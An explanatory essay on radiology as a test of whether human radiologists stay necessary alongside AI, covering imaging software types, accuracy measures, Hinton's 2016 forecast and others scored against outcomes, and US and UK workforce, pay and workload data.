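# Radiology as a Test of Whether Humans Stay Necessary Alongside AI

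## What radiologists do, and three claims about working with AI

Radiology is the branch of medicine that uses images of the inside of the body to find and treat disease. The images come from X-rays, computed tomography (CT, which builds cross-sections from many X-ray measurements), magnetic resonance imaging and ultrasound. A radiologist is a physician who interprets the images and reports to the doctor who ordered them.

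Radiology has taken up AI more than any other medical specialty. About three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by early 2026 were for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. The specialty has also become a standard example in arguments about AI and work, largely because the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and commentators draw different conclusions from that. Telling those conclusions apart requires some knowledge of what radiologists and the software do.

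### One chest CT, from referral to signed report

Suppose a 61-year-old man sees his family doctor about a two-month cough. He has also lost weight. The doctor requests a chest CT. The *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* is a guideline from the American College of Radiology, the main US professional body. Under this guideline, the request should include his signs and symptoms, and it helps to add a specific question. "Is there a tumour?" and "Has last spring's pneumonia cleared?" can lead to different scans and different reports.

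A radiologist may then review the order and change the protocol. This includes deciding whether to inject a contrast dye, how much of the body to scan, and whether a different examination would answer the question better. Interpretation starts only after a technologist has positioned the patient and run the scanner.

The finished scan, often several hundred thin slices, joins a worklist, the queue of unread studies. The radiologist opens it, scrolls through the slices and sees a nodule, a small round spot, in the right lung. This is image interpretation in the strict sense. She then opens a CT from three years earlier. If the nodule was already there and the same size, it is probably harmless; if it is new, it may be cancer. Comparing scans still means looking at images, but the radiologist needs more than the new scan to find the answer. The new scan also doesn't show whether the man smokes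 or what his doctor wanted to know. Contextual judgment means using such information from outside the image to decide what a finding means.

Then she writes the report. The College's suggested format covers the clinical background, the findings, anything that limited the examination, a comparison with earlier studies, an answer to the doctor's question and an "impression". The impression gives a diagnosis or a list of possible diagnoses and, where appropriate, advice on follow-up. Once she signs the report, it is final and becomes the definitive record of the examination. If she had seen something urgent, such as a collapsed lung, she would have telephoned.

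The College reserves interpretation for physicians, and a technologist's draft can count as an interpretation even if only the radiologist sees it. The rule applies to people, but software that drafts reports does much of what the rule forbids technologists to do.

After signing a report, radiologists still advise other doctors. Surgeons call to ask whether to operate, and colleagues ask for opinions in corridors and at case conferences. The College warns that radiologists often have neither the earlier scans nor an adequate history at hand when giving these opinions. Some radiologists also perform procedures, such as guiding a needle into the nodule to take a tissue sample. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa adds overseeing examinations and teaching trainees and technologists, and cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which staff radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time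 directly interpreting images.

### What the software does

Some AI tools only reorder the queue. This triage software analyses each scan as it arrives and alerts clinicians to any that may be urgent. Under the US device rules in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, such a tool does not point to a location in the image or remove any case from the queue. For the man with the cough, it could change only when the radiologist opens his scan. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) database lists a product of this type, Annalise Enterprise, with a decision date in March 2026.

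Detection software marks suspicious spots. Radiologists have had crude versions for mammograms (breast X-rays) since the late 1990s. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a current version that locates suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays and runs on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. Other software also characterises a spot by estimating how suspicious it is. Under the eCFR's *§ 892.2060 Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, the clinical user still makes the decisions about diagnosis and treatment. Under the rule for tools that both detect and characterise, the software is no substitute for a clinician's judgment that takes the patient's history into account, so the product's legal definition already requires contextual judgment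 from the clinician. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the FDA turned down a petition from the company Harrison.ai to exempt some radiology software from review, and firmly opposed treating detection and diagnosis tools as interchangeable.

Most of these products answer one question about one kind of scan. Mousa points out that a radiologist who wanted AI help with even a modest share of a day's cases would have to switch between dozens of models.

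Report-drafting software is newer and broader. *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) describes a tool in development that would write preliminary chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings. According to the company announcement *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), Harrison.ai's version drafts a report using the current image, earlier images, the clinical history and past reports, and the radiologist then edits and approves it. In the company's pilot reader study (an experiment in which radiologists interpret a fixed set of past cases), the drafts cut reporting time by 49 percent. The FDA has given the product "breakthrough" status but has not cleared it. By Harrison.ai's count, only 16 percent of devices that receive this status have reached the market with FDA authorisation.

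In autonomous reading, an AI issues a final result that no radiologist reviews. The Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained the first European certificate for this in 2022. Its product ChestLink reports chest X-rays that show no abnormality, according to Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application*. In September 2026 Vara (2026), a Berlin company, announced the first such certificate for breast screening. Its software may report clearly normal mammograms alone, and at least one radiologist reads every other examination. A second system monitors the first and returns a site to full human reading if performance signals drift outside set limits. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, notes that the certificate covers only organised screening, not patients with symptoms. Constantin contrasts Vara's software with detection and scoring tools,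 which run alongside the radiologist and never replace the read.

*Levels of Autonomous Radiology* (Ghuwalewala, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) borrows the six levels that engineers use for self-driving cars, from no automation to full automation. At level 2, software helps to prioritise cases and a radiologist approves every diagnosis. At level 3, the software decides alone under preset conditions, and a human takes over when those conditions aren't met. Oxipit's and Vara's products fit level 3, but only for normal images.

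### Measuring a reader

Comparisons between readers, human or machine, use two rates. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the reader flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients the reader clears. In a group of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have lung cancer, a reader with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity would on average flag 45 of the 50 patients with cancer and clear 855 of the 950 without it.

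| | Reader flags | Reader clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 45 (true positives) | 5 (false negatives) | 50 |
| No cancer | 95 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

A false negative is a missed disease, and a false positive is a false alarm. In this example, about one flag in three is correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 people had cancer, the same reader would flag 9 of them along with 99 healthy people, so one flag in twelve would be correct. This is why tests for uncommon diseases produce so many false alarms, and it matters most in screening, where nearly everyone is healthy.

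A single accuracy figure can mislead badly, because a reader who cleared all 1,000 patients in the table would be right 95 percent of the time but would find no cancer. Software typically produces a score and flags cases above a threshold that somebody chooses. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity by finding more cancers, but lowers specificity by causing more false alarms. An AI with higher sensitivity and lower specificity than a radiologist may simply be using a different threshold.

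### Three claims

People who expect AI to work with radiologists and not replace them may have any of three things in mind.

The employment claim is that AI will sustain or raise demand for radiologists. Mousa defends it by arguing that radiologists do much besides reading scans, and that doctors order more scans when scans become faster and cheaper.

The joint-accuracy claim is that a radiologist with AI reads more accurately than either alone. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gave Knowable Magazine a hypothetical example in which an AI detects 95 percent of lung nodules, radiologists detect 90 percent, and the radiologist still finds some of the 5 percent that the AI missed. How many she finds depends on whether the two miss the same nodules. Out of 1,000 nodules, the AI misses 50. If the radiologist's misses are unrelated to the AI's, she finds 45 of those 50 and the pair misses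 only 5. If the AI's 50 are the hardest ones to see, she may find hardly any. Combining two readers can also add false alarms. If each correctly clears 90 percent of healthy patients, their errors are unrelated, and every flag from either one counts, together they clear only 81 percent. So the pair gains only if the radiologist can tell which of the AI's flags to dismiss.

The oversight claim is that a human must check the AI's readings because humans catch errors that the AI cannot. Mousa mentions a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because of the bright streaks they leave on the image. A radiologist would recognise the staples. For the human check to be necessary, it must catch errors that no other safeguard, such as a second program, would catch, and those errors must matter enough to justify it.

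A hypothetical hospital with ten radiologists shows how the employment claim can be true while the other two are false. In one possible future, cheap AI reading doubles the number of scans, the law still requires a radiologist's signature on each, and the hospital hires two more radiologists. However, the AI reads scans most accurately on its own. The radiologists occasionally overrule it, usually wrongly, and a second program would have caught the few errors they correct.

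Suppose instead that the software issues results on the 800 easiest scans in every 1,000 and sends the other 200 to radiologists without an opinion. It makes no mistakes on its 800 that a human would have caught, and the radiologists are more accurate than it is on their 200. Together they are more accurate than either would be alone on all 1,000, but nobody checks the AI's readings or needs to. The hospital keeps four radiologists, and only the joint-accuracy claim holds.

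In a third version, three radiologists glance at every AI result. They change slightly more readings from right to wrong than from wrong to right, so the AI would make fewer errors alone. But the errors they correct include staples that the software misread as a bleed, which would have sent patients to emergency surgery, and no other safeguard catches these errors. Only the oversight claim is true here, because some errors do far more harm than others.

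### What "durable" adds

Each claim can describe today's tools correctly and fail for the next generation. A durable claim survives better AI.

A human checker raises accuracy only if she corrects more errors than she introduces, which gets harder as the AI improves. If *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that she corrects and *s* the share of its correct readings that she spoils, then *c* × *e* must be greater than *s* × (1 − *e*). Suppose a radiologist corrects half of the AI's errors and spoils 1 percent of its correct readings. If the AI errs on 50 scans in 1,000, she corrects 25 and spoils 9 or 10. If it errs on only 5 in 1,000, she corrects two or three and still spoils about 10. Even if she caught all five errors, she would add more errors than she removed. To remain useful, she would have to overrule the AI far more selectively, or its remaining errors would have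 to be unusually dangerous.

The argument that humans will stay necessary because they know the context has a similar problem. Harrison.ai's drafting tool already uses the patient's history and earlier reports, and Vara's software analyses up to three earlier rounds of screening images. Anyone making this argument therefore has to identify context that software will continue to lack, perhaps what a surgeon mentions in a corridor and nobody writes down.

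The employment claim could remain true even after any advantage in accuracy disappears, if demand for scans keeps growing or the law keeps requiring a signature. Mousa makes a more limited claim, offering radiology as a model for the first years of AI in a profession and granting that the model might no longer apply if AI capability rises sharply.

### Which evidence bears on which claim

Headcounts, vacancies and salaries are relevant only to the employment claim. They would look healthy even in the first version of the invented hospital, where the radiologists made the readings worse. Tests of standalone performance measure the AI's accuracy when no human reviews its output, which is one of the two baselines that the radiologist and AI together must beat for the joint-accuracy claim to hold. Reader studies can settle that claim for a given tool and set of cases, but only if they report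 results for the radiologist alone, the AI alone and the two together. Under the US rule for detection-and-diagnosis software, a manufacturer must measure the tool alone and show that readers do better with it than without it, but need not show that the assisted readers do better than the tool alone.

Screening trials make the same comparison on real patients and can count the cancers that appear after a negative result. Trials and national programmes that remove the human from some readings also test the oversight claim. Hospital records of overrides, where a radiologist's final decision contradicts the AI, are further evidence about oversight if someone later establishes who was right. Laws and insurance terms help explain why hospitals still pay for a human reader, so they are evidence about employment, but a legal duty to check does not show that the checking catches errors. To test durability,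 researchers would need to repeat the same measurements on successive generations of software, because a study of one tool cannot show whether the human contribution is growing or shrinking.

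## The forecasts and how they turned out

### What Hinton said

Hinton made his forecast in Toronto in 2016, at a conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, later posted the video. Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He said it was "just completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on examples, would do better than radiologists because it would get far more experience. He added that it might take ten years, but that there were plenty of radiologists already.

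Many retellings leave out Hinton's hedge. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025), a New York Times article, gives only the five-year figure, as does Knowable Magazine. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) changes ten years to "10 at most", which is firmer than anything Hinton said. The podcast site Data Skeptic includes the ten-year figure. So does a post on the forum of AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, which copies a magazine interview where Hinton gave the same two figures. The five-year period ended in 2021, but the ten-year period lasts until late 2026.

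In May 2025 Hinton told Lohr by email that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Two months later he restated the forecast in an interview, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). He said he had expected AI to interpret most medical images in about five years, "with radiologists just checking up on them". He thought he had been wrong "by about a factor of three", partly because he had underestimated how conservative the medical profession is.

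The clarification fits only half of the 2016 statement. Image recognition was deep learning's great success at the time, so "do better than radiologists" was probably a claim about reading scans. The advice to stop training people is harder to explain that way. A trainee learns the whole job, and US residencies in radiology often last five or six years. Stopping in 2016 would have made sense only if hospitals could do without the people due to qualify from about 2021. Gans likewise treats the prediction about the diagnostic task as within Hinton's expertise and the advice about training as outside it. The 2025 version also includes a radiologist who checks the AI's work, which the 2016 statement didn't mention.

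### The other forecasters

In the same year, the physicians Ziad Obermeyer and Ezekiel Emanuel wrote in the New England Journal of Medicine that machine learning would displace much of the work of radiologists and anatomical pathologists (doctors who examine tissue). Health Imaging's *3 ways machine learning will disrupt radiology* reports their reasoning that radiologists and pathologists mostly interpret digitised images, which a hospital can feed directly to an algorithm. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Primary Care*, a study of British family doctors, quotes their time scale as "years, not decades". They did not say what would happen to the radiologists and pathologists themselves.

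Langlotz (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?*, calls 2016 the peak of the hype and gives more examples of it. Richard and Daniel Susskind argued that much of doctors' work is routine once broken into parts. Andrew Ng, who founded Google's deep learning project, expected AI to replace radiologists before it replaced their executive assistants.

Richard Sutton, a leading AI researcher who shared the stage with Hinton, often appears on such lists too, but on little evidence. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that the video shows Sutton nodding. Gans adds that neither Sutton nor the third researcher on stage, Yoshua Bengio, pushed back. A nod can't be scored as a forecast because it has no date or terms.

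Radiologists also made forecasts, some of them more precise. In August 2016 Bradley Erickson of the Mayo Clinic told Mitchell (2016), in *Will computers replace radiologists?*, that within ten years computers could be reading most routine tests, such as mammograms and chest X-rays, leaving radiologists the abnormal findings and the invasive procedures. By December he had shortened his timeline. RSNA's *Not So Elementary* (2016), a report from the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America, says he expected AI to write reports for those two kinds of image in five years and for most imaging in 15 to 20. Eliot Siegel of the University of Maryland, who debated him at the meeting, predicted that there would be more radiologists in 20 years and that computers would write preliminary reports but not primary ones. Siegel expected the FDA to hesitate and asked whom a patient would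 sue. Erickson replied that heavy investment would bring political power and make regulators move faster.

In *Prediction Machines*, Gans and his co-authors answered Hinton by listing five roles that humans would keep "at least in the short and medium term": choosing the image, using live images during procedures, interpreting the machine's output, training machines on new technologies, and overriding the machine, perhaps because they have information it lacks. The last role is close to contextual judgment. The book did not promise these roles to radiologists, since other specialists might take them.

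Langlotz's 2019 forecast became the profession's standard reply: "Radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't." He repeated it to Knowable Magazine in 2026. The forecast has no date by which this will happen, and it predicts that some radiologists will be replaced, though by colleagues.

The most recent of these forecasts came from Mitchell Katz, who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the US. On 25 March 2026 he told a forum that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment", if hospitals were ready to take on the regulatory challenge. According to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace...*, he had in mind AI doing the first reads in breast screening, with radiologists double-checking the abnormal ones. Erickson had forecast nearly the same division of labour for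 2026.

Another executive on the panel, David Lubarsky, said his network's AI was "actually better than human beings", and that its negative results were wrong about 3 times in 10,000 for women not at high risk. Cancer is rare in that group, so the figure means little without the radiologists' error rate for the same women.

Doctors Council (2026), the union that represents doctors in Katz's system, responded by calling on the system's leaders to "value healers over algorithms". Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that any attempt at AI-only reads would immediately cause patient harm and death. This forecast can be tested, because Oxipit's software already has European permission to report normal chest X-rays on its own. In 2019 the investor Vinod Khosla made the opposite forecast, that radiologists still practising in ten years would be "causing deaths".

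### Scoring them

Most of these statements mix claims about what AI can do, whether hospitals adopt it and what happens to jobs, and each claim needs to be tested separately.

The capability part of a forecast comes true if AI, working alone, interprets the usual range of images at least as accurately as radiologists do. The adoption part comes true if, in Hinton's 2025 wording, AI interprets most images in ordinary practice and radiologists check its work. The job part comes true if fewer radiologists are working than when the forecaster spoke.

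By late 2026, AI had come close to radiologists in capability. Specialised programs match or beat radiologists on many single findings. RadLE 2.0, a 200-case exam from Ashoka University in India, tests broader reading and deducts points for confident errors. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best AI model 758, but that the leading model was almost level with radiologists on plain accuracy. On the first version of the exam, in September 2025, radiologists had scored 83 percent and the best model about 30 percent.

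Adoption is still far below the level that would confirm the forecast. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48 percent of radiologists used AI at all. The forecast about jobs was wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article gives economist Christoph Herpfer's count, which shows that the number of active US radiologists grew by about 10 percent over the decade.

| Forecast | Due | What AI can do | Whether hospitals adopt it | What happens to jobs |
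|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Wrong for 2021, close by 2026 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Obermeyer and Emanuel, 2016 | "Years, not decades" | Largely right | Wrong so far | No forecast |
| Erickson, 2016 | 2021 for reports, 2026 for most routine reads | Late for 2021, roughly right for 2026 | Wrong | No forecast of losses |
| Siegel, 2016 | 2036 | Too low: some AI now issues final reports | Right so far in the US | Right so far |
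| Langlotz, 2019 | No date | No forecast | Implied, and about half true | Little sign that users are replacing non-users |
| Katz, 2026 | "At this moment" | Disputed | Waiting on regulators | Not yet |

Hinton, Obermeyer and Emanuel, and Erickson all predicted AI's capability more accurately than its adoption, while Siegel, the sceptic, was more accurate about adoption. Langlotz's line that radiologists who use AI will replace those who don't has lasted well as a slogan, but a hospital that cannot fill its vacancies has little reason to drop a radiologist for not using AI.

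### Why the jobs survived

The usual explanation is that Hinton mistook a task for a whole job. David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, told Lohr that such predictions often "underestimate the complexity of the work that people actually do". Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has made the same point about radiology.

Radiologists do more than interpret images, which explains why the profession would not vanish but not why it grew. In the study that Mousa cites, radiologists spent 36 percent of their time directly interpreting images. Langlotz (2025), in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, averages two time studies and gets 67 percent for a wider category that includes performing procedures. If AI had taken over all of that work while everything else stayed the same, hospitals would have needed between a third and two-thirds fewer radiologist hours.

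Herpfer answers that doctors relieved of one task spend more time on the others, but that works only if someone wants and will pay for the extra consultations. A commenter on Mousa's article also pointed out that many radiologists now work remotely and do almost nothing except read images.

Hospitals mostly haven't used AI to replace reading time, and the larger mistake was to assume that they would as soon as it was good enough. Hinton blames doctors' conservatism, but some of that caution was sensible because, as Mousa reports, a tool's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on data from another hospital. Payment rules also matter because Medicare and Medicaid pay for a study only if a licensed physician does the final read.

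The history of mammography shows that payment can lead to wide adoption of a tool even when the tool doesn't improve results. In 2001, Medicare began paying extra for computer-aided detection, an early kind of software that marks suspicious areas on an image. By 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74 percent of US mammograms, although several large studies found that they detected no more cancer with it than without it.

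The financial case for replacing radiologists may be weaker this time. Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, answered Katz at a conference in April 2026. According to his figures, reported in AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, radiology labour makes up less than 1 percent of the department's $9.2 billion budget, and the department expects a $1.2 billion deficit within four years. Replacing every radiologist would therefore save less than $92 million a year. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes AI will rescue a health system's finances, but it doesn't answer Katz's other argument, that AI could give more women access to breast screening.

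Rising demand did the rest. Doctors ordered more scans, so modest savings in time per scan did not become savings in staff.

### Wrong date, right direction?

Hinton's defence is that he was early by a factor of three, which, taken literally, moves his five-year forecast to 2031. This defence is worth something only if he is held to the new date, because a forecaster who can keep moving the date can never be proved wrong. Under the revised forecast, AI should be interpreting most medical images by 2031, with radiologists checking its work. European regulators have already taken a step in that direction by allowing software to report some normal images on its own. But the revised forecast no longer includes a fall in jobs. Hinton now expects AI to make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient".

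Langlotz has come closer to agreeing with him. His 2025 paper divides the job into tasks, estimates how much time different kinds of AI would save on each, and multiplies the effects together. Where he found no published evidence, he used his own judgment. Most of the projected savings come from software that drafts reports, which he expects to cut interpretation time by 20 percent, and from software that removes normal studies from radiologists' workload, including half of all mammograms and 40 percent of X-rays. His central estimate is 33 percent fewer hours within five years, with a range of 14 to 49 percent.

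Langlotz still considers job losses unlikely, because he expects growth in imaging to more than offset the savings. By his own numbers, though, the two are close. To cancel a 33 percent cut in hours, the volume of work must grow by 49 percent in the same five years. He notes that CT, MRI and similar scans nearly doubled over the past decade, which is about 41 percent growth every five years. If all imaging grew that fast, total hours would still fall by about 5 percent. If the savings reached the top of his range, volume would have to almost double in five years to offset them.

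A shortage of radiologists could absorb a small fall in demand for their work. Langlotz warns that his estimates are probably at the high end because many hospitals won't adopt all the technology, and he says he did not model growth in the number of scans. Even so, Langlotz, who wrote the profession's favourite rebuttal, now expects AI to take over a large part of the work, and his reassurance about jobs depends on how many scans doctors order.

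### What one miss can show

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress, though people often cite Hinton's forecast as proof that AI researchers exaggerate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd himself had expected AI to reach 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 percent by September. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. What they promised in six months tended to take between six and 18, and the upper end of that range matches Hinton's factor of three.

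Todd's review covers mathematics, programming and company revenue, but not medical imaging. It also separates capability from jobs. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, so his findings are compatible with the radiology record. But they also show the danger of generalizing from Hinton's mistaken forecast. Anyone who had discounted every AI forecast in early 2025 because of it would have predicted capability less accurately.

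AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the opposite impression. By August 2026 the site had settled five forecasts, one as a hit and four as misses. One of the misses was "Radiologists obsolete", which had a 2021 deadline. But the site collects the "loudest" predictions, and bold forecasts with short deadlines come due first.

Selection matters even more with a single case. Suppose a good forecaster gets 80 percent of bold predictions right and a poor one gets 40 percent. If someone picks one prediction at random and it turns out wrong, the odds shift by a factor of three toward the poor forecaster, who misses 60 percent of the time rather than 20. But Hinton's prediction is famous because it failed, so it isn't a random pick. If each forecaster has made 20 independent predictions, the good one has a 99 percent chance of at least one miss and the poor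 one is practically certain to have one, so finding a miss barely helps to tell them apart.

The reasoning behind these forecasts is more informative than the fact that they missed. Obermeyer and Emanuel also argued that because images are digital, machines would displace radiologists' work, and they said little about what hospitals would do in between. Erickson, who knew hospitals from the inside, expected them to move faster than they did. These errors are hardly independent, since all the forecasters were reacting to the same advances in image recognition. But they share a weakness that anyone can look for in a new forecast, which is how it gets from what the technology can do to what hospitals will do with it.

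Gans draws a more hopeful lesson. He writes that radiologists were supposed to be the canary in the coal mine, and a living canary is good evidence that the air is safe, so their survival should raise confidence that AI will not displace people elsewhere. That inference holds only if AI has had the chance to replace radiologists. Hospitals have rarely let AI read scans without one, so the past decade provides little evidence about what happens to the job when they do. The reader who brought up remote radiologists in reply to Mousa also expected AI to affect software developers differently, because no such regulatory and payment hurdles protect them.

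## Jobs, pay and workload since 2016

The number of radiologists in the United States has grown slowly since 2016. Christoph Herpfer puts the growth at about 10 percent in ten years, which is consistent with a Yale team's count of 34,328 practising radiologists in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports that the number per 100,000 people rose from 11.1 to 11.5 over the same period, so about two-thirds of the growth only kept pace with population growth. The Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, the research institute of the American College of Radiology, found a faster rise of 17.3 percent between 2014 and 2023.

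### Training places, pay and vacancies

Headcount is a poor measure of demand because it also depends on how many doctors hospitals trained years earlier and how many have since left. US programmes offered 1,090 radiology training places in 2010 and 1,449 in 2025, an increase of a third. But the Neiman Institute found that the share of radiologists leaving the workforce each year also rose, from 1.1 percent in 2014 to 2.5 percent in 2022. In a workforce of about 37,500, that is an increase from roughly 410 departures a year to 940, which is larger than the increase in training places. Most of the rise in departures came before the pandemic, and the College suggests burnout as a possible cause.

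Hospitals have kept adding training places, the opposite of what Hinton advised. In the 2026 Match, the annual process that assigns American medical graduates to training posts, programmes offered a record 1,478 places in diagnostic and interventional radiology, 5 percent more than the year before (Radiology Business, *Match Day 2026*, 2026). But fewer people applied. Programmes filled 97.6 percent of their places in 2026, compared with all but one in 2022 (AuntMinnie, 2026). Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she worries talk of AI will put students off. The Match figures don't include students' reasons for choosing a specialty, and the main diagnostic programmes still had 1,741 applicants for 1,083 places.

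Pay and vacancies are better evidence of demand. In a survey by the medical news site Medscape, full-time US radiologists reported average earnings of $571,000 for 2025, up 9 percent in a year. AuntMinnie's *Radiology among top specialties for pay, compensation growth* puts the rise for all physicians at about 3 percent and cites a pay consultant who attributes radiologists' raise to strong demand and the growth of remote work. Mousa, using different figures, gives an average of $520,000 in 2025 and calculates that this was 48 percent more than in 2015, before adjusting for inflation.

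In May 2026 the recruiting platform RadBoard counted 7,469 radiology job postings, about one for every five working radiologists, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days. Many of the 7,469 postings must be for vacancies left by radiologists who moved to other employers. The advertised salaries are high, with an average maximum of $672,000, but AuntMinnie's *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns* notes that these figures are not actual earnings. In a survey by the American College of Radiology and a managers' association, 67 percent of radiologists said their practices were understaffed, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR/RBMA workforce survey*.

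Radiologists' pay has risen three times as fast as other doctors' pay, and a fifth of job postings stay open for months, so employers want more radiologists than they can find. This supports the employment claim for the past decade, but it doesn't explain where the demand came from.

### More scans, and harder ones

Matthew Davenport, a radiologist at Michigan Medicine, and his colleagues produced the most detailed recent American figures on workload by analysing 46 million examinations at about 170 practice sites in 19 states. Radiology Business' *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden* reports that volume grew by about 31 percent between 2018 and early 2024, or almost 5 percent a year. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing the same journal, gives 25 percent for 2018 to early 2025. The number of working radiologists at Davenport's sites grew by nearly 24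 percent, so the practices seem to have met most of the extra demand by adding radiologists.

The average radiologist in the study read 49.1 examinations a day in 2018 and 49.4 at the end, but one quarter of the radiologists went from 56.6 a day to 73.9, while another quarter went from nearly 79 to 54. The published averages aren't quite consistent, because radiologists also worked about 5 percent fewer days per calendar quarter, and multiplying the three changes gives growth of less than 20 percent, not 31. Presumably some of the averages cover only part of the group. Still, the flat daily count suggests that software has not made reading much faster.

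One way to reconcile them is to suppose that each examination takes more work than it used to. Radiologists could then be reading faster and still finish only 49 a day. AuntMinnie's *Is more reliance on advanced imaging leading to higher workloads?* describes a single hospital where inpatients had fewer X-rays and ultrasound scans per admission in 2023 than in 2012, but about a fifth more CT and MRI scans, which take longer to read.

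Patients' results also take longer to arrive. A Neiman Institute study of 2.6 million examinations found that the average time to interpretation rose from 2.2 hours in 2014 to 4.6 hours in 2023, and more than quadrupled for CT (AuntMinnie, *Imaging exam interpretation times show sharp increase*). With 2024 data added, the total increase reached 177 percent, nearly all of it since 2022 (AuntMinnie, *Imaging turnaround times continued to climb in 2024*).

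Ageing appears to account for only a small part of the growth in scans, although it is the usual explanation and older people do have more of them. The Neiman Institute's *Projected US Imaging Utilization, 2025 to 2055*, by Christensen, Drake and colleagues, combined insurance claims from 2018 to 2022 with census population forecasts by age and sex. It projected that imaging will grow by between 16.9 and 26.9 percent by 2055 if people go on having scans at current rates, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *No end in sight for radiologist shortage*. That is between 0.5 and 0.75 percent a year, whereas imaging at Davenport's sites grew by almost 5 percent a year. Some of the sites' growth may have come from absorbing competitors, since radiology practices have been merging, and ageing may have a larger effect this decade than later. Even so, most of the growth must come from doctors ordering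 more scans for each patient.

How often doctors order scans depends partly on things that have little to do with AI. In England, the number of CT scans ordered in emergency departments doubled between 2016/17 and 2023/24, although the number of visits per head of population stayed the same. The Royal College of Radiologists suspects that doctors sometimes order a scan when they should examine the patient or ask a senior colleague. Who reads the images also matters. In a Neiman study of 24.2 million Medicare office visits, described in Imaging Technology News' *Study Reveals Higher Imaging Use When Ordering Clinicians Interpret Their Own Imaging* (2026), the odds of a scan were nearly three times as high when the ordering clinician interpreted it as when a radiologist did.

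*Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* projects that the number of radiologists will grow from 37,482 in 2023 to 47,119 by 2055 (25.7 percent) if training places stop growing, or to 52,591 if they continue to grow. A later Neiman estimate, which assumes that radiologists keep leaving at the higher rate seen since the pandemic, puts growth at 20.9 percent. The institute compares these figures with the projected growth in imaging and concludes that the shortage will neither ease nor worsen.

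Radiologists on social media doubted that anyone can forecast their labour market 30 years ahead, Radiology Business reports in *Radiologists skeptical of projections that rad shortages will persist into 2055*. Recent experience supports their doubt, since scan volume at Davenport's sites grew more in six years than the institute expects nationally in 32. Comparing the two growth rates also assumes that a radiologist in 2055 will do no more work than one does today, which AI might change.

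### Shortage and hiring freezes in Britain

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* has data from every radiology department in the National Health Service (NHS). The number of consultants, who are fully trained specialists, grew by 4.3 percent in a year to the equivalent of 4,396 full-time posts. In England, the number of complex scans, mostly CT and MRI, grew by 9 percent. The College calculates that the UK is short of 2,313 consultants, or 32 percent of the number it needs, up from 29 percent a year earlier, though the method changed somewhat between the two years. It expects the shortage to reach 40 percent by 2030.

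The 32 percent figure is an estimate of what safe care requires, made by a body that represents radiologists, not a count of jobs on offer. In 2025, 38 percent of departments had a hiring freeze at some point, twice as many as in 2024. One radiologist who finished the specialty exams in March 2025 could not get a post until December, because hospitals kept cancelling positions for lack of money. Meanwhile, hospitals still needed scans read but did not always hire employees to read them. The NHS spent £362 million on outside reporting companies, overtime and temporary staff, enough to pay 3,033 full-time consultants.

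Young British doctors do not seem to be avoiding radiology. About 11 applied for each first-year training place in 2025, compared with four in 2013.

The census also lists 10.3 radiologists per 100,000 people in the UK, 13.1 in France, 23.3 in Italy and 27 in Sweden. These figures are from a single point in time, so they can't show what has happened since 2016. But Sweden has more than twice as many radiologists per person as the UK, even though hospitals in all four countries can buy much the same software. This suggests that budgets and training policy have affected headcount far more than AI has.

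None of these British or American numbers measures who reads scans more accurately. The closest is the census finding that 86 percent of department heads worry about the quality of the reports they buy from outside companies, but this is their opinion of other radiologists' work and not a count of errors.

### How much of the job is reading?
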